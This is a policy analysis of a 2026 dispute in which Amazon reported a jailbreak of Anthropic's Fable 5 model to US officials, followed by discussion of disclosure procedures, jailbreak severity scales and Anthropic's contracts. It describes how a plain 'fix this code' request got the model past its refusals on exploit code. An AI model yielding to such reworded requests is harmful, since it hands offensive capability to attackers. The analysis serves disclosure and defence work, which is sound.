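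In Amazon's defence, a full comparison takes time, and if the flaw had been serious, attackers could have used it while the researchers were still testing. An early warning is reasonable if the finder also explains what it has not checked. But the researchers already had the prompts and the test code, so they could probably have run the missing check on a few other labs' models within a day or so. Officials would then have known whether the problem was in Fable or in AI models generally.

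### Reporting without a procedure

Amazon also had no agreed procedure to follow. Just Security reports that President Trump, in his first week back in office in 2025, rescinded a Biden-era order under which the Commerce Department was to collect the results of safety testing on powerful models. The clearinghouse planned under the executive order of 2 June 2026 would probably sort reports of jailbreaks, but officials were still setting it up when Amazon went to the government, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

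Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the model's developer and let it patch the problem. Amazon may have told Anthropic, but it left Anthropic almost no time to patch.

A partner can be right to speak up without a procedure, since it would otherwise have to stay silent about even a disastrous flaw. Sources told Axios that Amazon shared the report itself with administration officials, in addition to making a phone call. But there was no rule about who had to read the report, or whether Anthropic should see it, before the government acted. Anthropic said that officials gave it only verbal evidence.

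Even within Amazon's leadership, there seems to be some unease about this approach. The AI researcher Andrew Ng sits on the company's board, which his newsletter disclosed in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The article questioned whether it is wise for governments to intervene in model releases and argued that any intervention should at least follow "a predictable process".

### Amazon's conflicting interests

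As a shareholder, Amazon had good reason to keep quiet. GeekWire put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $13 billion, with as much as $20 billion more planned. (Roytburg's figures of $8 billion and up to $25 billion are consistent with this if Amazon had already paid $5 billion of the later commitment.) Roytburg writes that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. An order that switched off Anthropic's best model months before its listing put some of the investment's value at risk. A shareholder might also fear the damage from a major cyberattack using Fable, but that would be a reason to press Anthropic for a fix before going to the government.

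As a supplier of computing power, Amazon also had an interest in staying silent, though a weaker one than one might expect. Jassy told investors in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and that he expected the same in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). If Anthropic had needed fewer chips without Fable, Amazon could probably have sold much of the spare capacity to other customers.

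Amazon's position as a seller of models is more ambiguous. It earns money from Claude on Bedrock, but it also sells models from OpenAI and Meta there, as well as its own, so a customer who loses Fable may buy another model from Amazon. Two analysts gave Roytburg a cynical reading of Amazon's position. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud industry, said that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group said that Amazon was losing the race to build frontier models and so would not suffer much if the leader had a setback. Jassy has since said that Amazon can have a "wildly successful business" without a frontier model of its own. He would be unlikely to admit the opposite, but the possible gain to Amazon's own models from a few weeks without Fable does look small compared with its stake in Anthropic.

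Amazon's work for the government was probably its strongest incentive to report the flaw. Federal agencies buy cloud services from AWS, and Amazon benefits if officials see it as a company they can turn to for advice. Amazon would also have been in an awkward position if officials had learned of the flaw elsewhere and then found out that Amazon already knew.

None of this establishes why Jassy spoke. The largest known financial incentives favoured silence, which makes it less likely that he set out to damage a rival, but he may still have wanted to please officials. The administration's public account did little to clarify these motives. Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, called the source a "highly credible trusted partner" and did not mention that the partner sold competing models.

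### The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" designation

Amazon's position as a contractor was more delicate because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in their dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Herrera and Nolan report that the government had never before applied that label to a US business, and that it barred the military from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them in work on Pentagon contracts. The administration also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models. Roytburg reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

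Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the scope of the ban mattered to them. A ban limited to Pentagon contracts meant keeping Claude out of those projects. If it had covered everything a contractor does, the three companies might have had to choose between working for the Pentagon and selling Claude, even to ordinary businesses. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the broader version, saying the ban stopped the department's partners from using Anthropic's products at all. The three companies evidently assumed the narrower one, since they continued to sell Claude commercially and all offered Fable 5 until the export order forced it offline.

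The courts have since disagreed about the designation. A federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

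The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could eventually matter for hosts too. Just Security quotes a presidential memorandum of 5 June under which "no commercial entity" is to be able to disable or materially change, without the government's approval, an AI system the military depends on. Anthropic can't access Bedrock's copies of Claude, which might ease the worry about Anthropic's influence. But Amazon can presumably switch those copies off, so the government could have the same worry about Amazon.

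### Who was responsible for the shutdown

Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. He probably could not have predicted a worldwide shutdown, because the government had never used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model. But he could have expected officials to react more harshly to a warning about Anthropic than to the same warning about another lab, so he had reason to be especially careful about what he told them and how much context he gave.

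Amazon is responsible for how accurate and complete its report was, and for how long it gave Anthropic to respond. The administration chose to use export law, set the deadline and singled out one lab. It also had an office, CAISI, that could test whether weaker models gave the same results. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic, telling Axios that officials would never have acted if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". But Anthropic's reluctance to pause does not explain why officials needed an order that covered allied governments and Anthropic's own staff.

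On this record, telling officials was defensible, but it was much harder to defend doing so within two days of the release, apparently without explaining how other models performed. Amazon's conduct after the order is also open to criticism. It stepped back from the negotiations, according to Herrera and Nolan, and did not describe the finding in public. Meanwhile, Sacks was telling the public that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon usable. Amazon knew what its researchers had and had not shown, and could have corrected that impression in a few sentences. It did at least help in private. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government over the following two weeks.

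### The security professionals' letter

The security profession directed its public criticism mainly at the government. Stamos organized the open letter of 14 June, whose signatories asked the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. Nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June, according to Axios, including Wysopal, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. The signatories argued that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year", and that taking Fable away hurt defenders more than attackers.

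The letter is better evidence about the general state of AI hacking than about Amazon's finding. Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. The signatories also included employees of at least two Anthropic shareholders, Nvidia and, according to Kahn, Google. But the signatories used these models in their own work, and their claim that other models could do what Fable had done agrees with Anthropic's later tests.

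Moussouris had dealt with a flawed export rule before. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to the controls in terms so broad that they also covered reporting security flaws. She spent years helping to renegotiate the agreement. She and others eventually won exemptions for defensive work, but only after years of uncertainty, so she had reason to doubt that officials could take just a weekend to write a rule that exempted such work.

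### Whether labs will be less open with officials

Some observers worried more about the precedent than about Fable. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage labs from being transparent with the government about future models. Labs have a reason to show officials less if they expect them to order a shutdown over a small flaw. Security experts also told Axios that labs might remove abilities that defenders rely on.

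Labs may also become more cautious about seeking outside opinions. Kahn reports that a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by asking Moussouris to review the paper, because officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". If a reviewer's supposed politics can count against a lab, the lab may prefer to keep a disputed finding to itself.

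In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic promised officials earlier testing of both models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and its reports on misuse before publication. These promises count against the simplest version of Murphy's warning. However, Anthropic negotiated them while its two best models were under export controls, and a person familiar with the affair had already predicted to Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House". Labs can hand over everything officials ask for and still become slower to volunteer doubtful results. Outsiders would struggle to detect that change.

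### Amazon and Anthropic after June

One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic. The two companies have been polite in public. Anthropic did not name Amazon in its statement on the night of the shutdown, and by the end of June the two were working together on the severity scale for jailbreaks. Fable returned to AWS soon after 1 July.

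Amazon took over the review of Fable traffic on Bedrock, so only Amazon could see that evidence. Customers' complaints about data leaving Amazon probably explain the change better than trust does, though a lab that deeply mistrusted Amazon might also have resisted it.

Amazon and Anthropic still have a very large commercial relationship. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, according to Gerut. That income probably reflects Anthropic's latest funding round and is weak evidence of how the two companies got on in June. On the July earnings call, Jassy presented Bedrock as offering every kind of model: "It's not just Anthropic; it's not just OpenAI." A company that sells many labs' models would say much the same in any year, so the remark may not be a sign of distance from Anthropic.

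In late August, Anthropic and AWS were among more than 100 organizations that signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Signing a letter with so many others is easy, and companies with this much money invested in each other would probably cooperate in public whether or not they trusted each other. Whether Anthropic gives Amazon's researchers the same early access to its next models would be a better test of that trust.

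## Procedures for reporting and rating a jailbreak

Amazon had no agreed procedure to follow, unlike people who find flaws in ordinary software, who have had one for decades. Labs and researchers have been trying to adapt that procedure to jailbreaks, and the dispute over Fable 5 made that work more urgent. They have made much more progress on how to describe a jailbreak's severity than on who decides when the finder and the lab disagree.

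### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Someone who finds a software flaw first sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The two then agree on an embargo, a period in which the finder keeps quiet while the maker writes and distributes a fix. When the embargo ends, one or both publish an advisory so that users know to update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. The deadline keeps the maker from putting off the fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

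If the maker doesn't answer, disputes the flaw, or is one of many companies using the same faulty component, the finder can go to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, CERT/CC arranges fixes across the affected companies and helps set embargoes, and no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. CERT/CC can't order a company to fix a flaw, but its usual policy is to publish the flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists.

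By this standard, Amazon gave Anthropic hardly any time. However, the software deadlines are based on the assumptions that a flaw takes weeks of engineering to fix and that publishing it will eventually help users, and neither is clearly true of a jailbreak.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to handle

A bug usually affects one product, but a jailbreak may work on models from several labs that share no code. Someone who reports a jailbreak to only one lab may therefore leave the others exposed. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

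It is also hard to tell when a lab has fixed a jailbreak. A programmer can often remove a bug completely, but a lab responds to a jailbreak by training its classifiers to recognize the reported technique and close variants, and a new wording may still get through. Google has cited this difficulty in arguing against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a lab block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique took less than three weeks, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on speed but doesn't show that the underlying weakness has gone.

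Publishing a jailbreak is also less useful than publishing a software flaw. Software users need to know about a flaw so they can install the patch, but Anthropic updates Fable's safeguards centrally, so its users have nothing to install. An attacker, however, could immediately use a published jailbreak on any model that still lacked a fix. If a lab has released a model's weights for download, it can't recall the copies. Publication still lets outsiders judge how well labs protect their models, but a summary without the working prompts would usually be enough for that.

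### Where a finder can report today

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the lab grades their findings by a rubric they can't see. Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover even jailbreaks it has already resolved. The agreements don't clearly allow participants to warn a second lab whose model has the same weakness, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements can prevent disclosure to governments indefinitely.

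Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in better terms for people who find jailbreaks, since both have reported them and Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. But most of their complaints concern published terms that anyone can check.

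Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected labs, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the shutdown, which seems plausible because the programme was announced on the day the controls were lifted.

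Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a more general system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They want people who find flaws to submit standard reports and follow agreed rules while testing, so that developers can reproduce each problem and judge its urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbour). Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

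The safe harbour matters most to independent researchers, who may break a lab's usage policy just by testing. Amazon has its own lawyers and could call the White House, so it would have gained more from the standard report than from the safe harbour, at least if the form had a field for which other models the finder had tried. Officials apparently lacked that comparison in June.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage and note that it depends on labs choosing to engage. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and hold everyone to a short embargo. A partner would then not have to choose whether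 to tell the lab or officials first.

### A common scale for severity

In June, Anthropic and the administration had no shared way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

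A grader scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output full of false leads scores lower, because the attacker still has to know which parts to trust.
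- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is public, or might as well be, gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

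If capability gain is zero, the grader rates the finding CJS-0 without scoring the other criteria. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the grader may raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include an especially dangerous single output, the lack of a near-term fix, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with others.

Because capability gain depends on what else is available, the same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe, but one that leads a model to it today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it.

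Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The comparison is useful, but the basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall when attackers get better tools. A CJS rating can fall for that reason, so it needs a date and a list of the tools the grader compared.

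### Scoring Amazon's finding

The following scoring is an illustration based on public facts, not a rating by Anthropic, Amazon or the government. Its main evidence is Anthropic's retests on weaker models.

| Criterion | What is known | Illustrative score | What would raise the score or the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models matched both kinds of result | Zero | A flaw or exploit that only a Mythos-class model could produce |
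| Breadth | The request to fix code worked on several flaws in different programs | Above zero | Success on other offensive tasks, such as breaking into a network |
| Ease of weaponization | The prompt was simple, but the researchers took several manual steps afterwards | Low to middling | A working attack from one prompt |
| Discoverability | Programmers type such requests every day, and the wording is now public | Full | Already at the maximum |

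The first row makes the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other three. That rating fits Anthropic's view, which is unsurprising because Anthropic wrote much of the scale after the dispute and supplied the test results.

A small disagreement about the first score, capability gain, could produce a noticeably larger one about severity. Anthropic wrote in its June outline of the criteria that a jailbreak should score "low" on capability gain if weaker models can reach the same capability, but "low" does not necessarily mean zero. If a grader gave the finding one point, perhaps because Fable's output was tidier or more reliable than the other models', the remaining criteria would count in full, including the maximum for discoverability, and the finding could be rated Low or above.

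The severity scale is also in some tension with Anthropic's list of what Fable should refuse. Anthropic puts exploit development in its "high-risk dual use" category, which it expects to block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet it described what the Amazon technique unlocked as routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Both positions can be defended, because Moussouris described the code as scripts for testing repairs, which is normal defensive practice. But a partner reading the list could reasonably have concluded that Fable had done something it was supposed to refuse, even though the result carries no weight on the severity scale.

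The rating could have changed if someone had tested the technique on harder targets. If "fix this code" had led Fable to a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had missed it, capability gain would have been well above zero. A grader could also have raised the final level because of that one output, even if the technique was unreliable.

Nobody had the retests on 11 June, so an honest first rating would have been provisional. The scale would still have helped, because graders have to consider what other tools can do before they give a score. It would have done less to change the minds of officials who thought a much worse jailbreak was coming, because it rates only techniques that someone has already found. Those officials could have used the discretion to raise the level, but the draft does not say who holds it.

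### Later versions and other scales

The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's, and all four companies named as drafting the CJS scale belong to the Forum, so the new system may well be the draft's successor. It was still a proposal on 10 November 2026. The closest thing to adoption is Anthropic's plan to use its own framework to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

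Another scale could rank the same jailbreaks quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 in which the share of vendors affected counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, and two further measures for 30% each. The score is meant to reflect breadth, flexibility across subjects, and the danger of the output. A technique that worked on every model tested would get 4 points out of 10 from breadth alone.

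If the Amazon request gets past every lab's safeguards, it scores those 4 points on 0DIN's scale, but its CJS rating moves towards zero because other models give the same help. 0DIN's approach suits a coordinator deciding how many companies to warn. The CJS approach is better for deciding whether one model should stay on sale, which was the question in June.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

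The Forum also runs a private channel between companies. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability, so Amazon's finding was the kind of information the agreement was meant to cover.

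Outsiders initially had little idea whether anyone used the channel. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades labs on safety, found it unclear how the channel was implemented. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 says that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks, which had helped them improve their safeguards. The update gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell whether members share these weekly or have done so a few times. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel.

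A month before the Fable affair, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished information sharing from reporting incidents to a government. Sharing is continuous, mutual and usually voluntary, and it works only while participants trust that it won't lead to penalties. Incident reporting goes one way, to an authority, after an event that meets a defined threshold, and usually because a law requires it. Amazon's call to officials fit neither description, because it was voluntary, like sharing, but went to people with the power to penalize Anthropic, and no threshold defined when it was appropriate.

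If Amazon had used the Forum's channel, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft could have checked within days whether their own models behaved the same way. Their checks would have produced roughly the comparison Anthropic made later. These companies had less reason than Anthropic to understate the finding, though as rivals they might have had some reason to exaggerate it. Press accounts of the affair do not mention the Forum.

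The brief names six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's supplier SpaceX is not among them. Under the agreement, recipients may use shared information only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and detecting threats. Notifying a government is not on the published list, and in May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. A member that learned of a jailbreak through the channel might therefore be less free to tell officials than if it had found the jailbreak itself.

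### Channels to the government

Section 2(d) of the executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", provides for a clearinghouse. Anthropic, which has promised to take part, describes it as an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. This wording clearly covers flaws in ordinary software, which models like Mythos can find in large numbers, but it may not cover flaws in a model's own safeguards.

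A report like Amazon's can contain both software bugs and a jailbreak. The bugs that Fable finds in someone else's program should go to whoever maintains the program, and the wording that made Fable look for them should go to Anthropic. Reporting bugs to maintainers hardly mattered in Amazon's tests, because the researchers used flaws that were already catalogued or that they had planted. A partner that found new bugs in a widely used program would have to make two disclosures, possibly with different deadlines.

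Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, which gives the government another source of information. It has also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. But it has not said how severe a jailbreak must be to count as "significant", or how long it may take to report one. It promises to investigate and triage first, so what officials hear from it depends on its own judgement of severity. If it tied the promise to a level on the CJS scale, a partner would at least know which findings Anthropic had promised to report, and could just check that it had reported them.

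### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A company may fear being sued if it tells the government about a jailbreak. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was written to remove that fear for ordinary cyber threats. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with federal agencies, and protects them from lawsuits when they follow its rules. Sharing is voluntary, does not count as an antitrust violation and does not waive legal privilege. The information the government receives is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

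A jailbreak report probably does not qualify as an indicator. An indicator can describe a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control, but the Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. Fable's classifiers mostly protect other people's systems from what Fable might help an attacker do. A lawyer could argue that this is close enough, particularly if an attacker has already used the jailbreak against a real target. Information about that attack, or about a newly discovered bug in a program, would fit the definition of an indicator much more easily.

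To get protection from lawsuits, a company must also send the information to the government through the Department of Homeland Security's system, with a few exceptions. A telephone call to the Treasury Secretary would probably not count. The Act also restricts the use of shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. If Amazon had sent its finding through the protected route and the finding had qualified, Anthropic might have had another argument against an export order based on it.

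Nor does the Act override contracts between companies, so a confidentiality clause could still bind a partner that had followed every other rule.

Congress also made the Act temporary. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and a spending law in November revived it only until 30 January 2026. Protection after that date has depended on further renewals, so a partner's lawyers would need to check the Act's status on the day of the report. The Forum's May brief warned that legal ambiguity about what companies may share can undermine information sharing, and the Act's uncertain status adds to that ambiguity.

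### Who decides when the lab and the partner disagree

Neither the severity scale nor the Forum's published terms name an arbiter. The lab decides whether to change its safeguards or withdraw the model, and the partner decides whether to drop the matter or take it further, within the limits of its contract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting a finder who disputes a lab's grade appeal to an independent expert. The lab could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include these cases.

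When someone finds a software flaw, their threat to publish it gives the maker a reason to take the report seriously. A responsible partner can't make the same threat with a dangerous jailbreak, because attackers could use the published details. The nearest substitute is going to the government, though the partner then has much less control over what happens next.

In June the government made the final decision. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Although labs in the US show their models to officials voluntarily, "approve" describes fairly well what happened once the export order was in place.

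OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies are modeling it on the self-regulatory organization that oversees American brokers, which can fine and expel its members. A body with similar powers could rule on disputed jailbreaks if its founders gave it that job. Google would then help run the body while owning part of Anthropic and selling a rival model, so a partner or lab that lost a case would have some reason to question the ruling.

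## Anthropic's contracts with its hosts and investors

Whether a partner may take a disputed finding to officials depends first on the agreements it has signed. Most such agreements are private, but Anthropic had to describe its own when it went public. It filed a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The statement took effect on 18 November, when Anthropic priced its shares at $83. The filings cover money and ownership in detail, but include much less about what a host may do with a safety finding.

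### What Anthropic must pay its hosts

Anthropic has agreed to pay each of its three largest hosts a minimum amount, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms in the amendment of 2 November.

| Host | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic spends less or wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
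| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only for a material breach that Amazon fails to cure |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only for a breach by Microsoft, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion total Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Rijo gives Google's minimum in the October filing as $114.5 billion. Google and Anthropic were still amending their agreement that month, which may explain the increase. The new figure excludes a further purchase of Google's TPU chips for 2028 to 2031, estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion.

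Some published totals overstate the firm commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has pledged "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That total combines the three October minimums with $120.5 billion for SpaceX. But the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and the full amount can shrink or disappear under certain conditions, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out.

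Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon began in May 2026, so when Jassy spoke to officials in June, Anthropic already had to pay Amazon for the next ten years. Anthropic could not have punished Amazon by moving its work to Google, because it would still have owed Amazon the minimum. As a supplier, Amazon therefore had little to fear from annoying Anthropic, as long as Anthropic stayed solvent and had no grounds to claim a breach of contract.

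Anthropic is in a weaker position if a government takes one of its models off the market. Kahn reports that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while much of its own spending is fixed. It could survive a short interruption, since on 30 September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due in the following year. It has since sold new shares worth about $79 billion before fees. A long shutdown would be more dangerous, unless the contracts excuse payment when a government order stops Anthropic from selling its models. Commercial contracts often contain such a clause, but the published summaries of Anthropic's contracts do not mention one.

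The hosts also sell Claude. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A host could therefore hurt Anthropic by no longer selling Claude, even if it did not interfere with training.

### The milestones behind Google's and Amazon's money

Some of the investment that Google and Amazon have promised is conditional. Rijo reports from the exhibits (the contracts filed with the prospectus) that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon announced in April that it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026) says the later money depends on "certain commercial milestones", and the exhibits link Amazon's funding to computing capacity. Anthropic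 blacked out both the revenue targets and the units of capacity.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by 30 June, with $8 billion in convertible notes and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock, according to EconoTimes. Another $15 billion was still available. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon is about six times the $18 billion.

None of the reported milestones depends on a safety test, but a safety dispute could still affect whether Anthropic meets them. If an order like the one in June kept a leading model off the market for several months, Anthropic might miss a revenue target and lose access to some of Google's money just when it needed cash. Google would then have to make a financial decision about a lab whose models compete with Gemini. Because the targets are secret, outsiders can't tell how likely this is. Amazon's milestones look less sensitive to a shutdown, since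 chips can arrive on schedule while a model is offline.

### Non-voting stock and ownership caps

Anthropic says its non-voting stock, Class N, has the same rights as the Class A stock sold to the public except on voting and conversion. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated third party. A pension fund that bought Amazon's shares could therefore vote them, although Amazon could not. Those votes would have little influence, because the founders and a trust control most decisions.

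Cape Fear Advisors found in the 10 November amendment that Amazon has agreed to cap its ownership at 12% and Google at 14.99%. Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the listing price, or about 120 million shares at $83. Using the option would reduce the amount remaining under a linked financing agreement. The October filing described the purchase as possible and did not record one.

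Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic may be larger than its 12% cap suggests. At the end of September, Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion, with $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in preferred stock. Based on Cape Fear Advisors' per-share figures, that holding corresponds to about 3.5 billion common shares. The $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last private funding round implies a total of about 16 billion shares, so Amazon's economic interest looks closer to a fifth. The notes are loans until Amazon converts them, and the cap probably limits how much stock it can hold at one time. Amazon does not disclose a percentage, as Fortune (2026) noted in June.

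Amazon's and Google's lack of votes also makes their ties to Anthropic harder to follow. Companies list their principal shareholders and related parties in a prospectus, but the definitions of both depend on voting securities. Cape Fear Advisors observed that Amazon and Google therefore fall outside those parts of Anthropic's prospectus, although few companies have closer ties to Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to Anthropic in its filings as "a private company".

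The main consequence for safety is that a strategic investor cannot outvote Anthropic's management on whether to fix or withdraw a model. The investor can try to persuade the company or use whatever powers it has as a host. If both fail, its only remaining option may be to tell someone outside.

### What the filings disclose about safety terms

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits in October. Rijo's list includes an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, a credit agreement, and documents on pay, offices and governance. It includes no cloud hosting contract and no separate agreement on testing models or reporting flaws. The public record therefore lacks the hosting contracts, which are the most likely place for rules on suspending service or sharing a safety finding.

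| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| Investors' rights to information | Anthropic filed the investors' rights agreement |
| Confidentiality between Anthropic and its hosts | Unknown, because the hosting contracts are not among the listed exhibits |
| A host's right to suspend Anthropic | Unknown for the same reason, though the hosts publish their standard terms |
| Anthropic's right to cancel | The prospectus summarizes it |
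| Telling a government about a safety finding | No reported term, and the hosting contracts could contain one |
| Chip prices, Google's revenue targets, Amazon's capacity units, several conversion prices | Blacked out |

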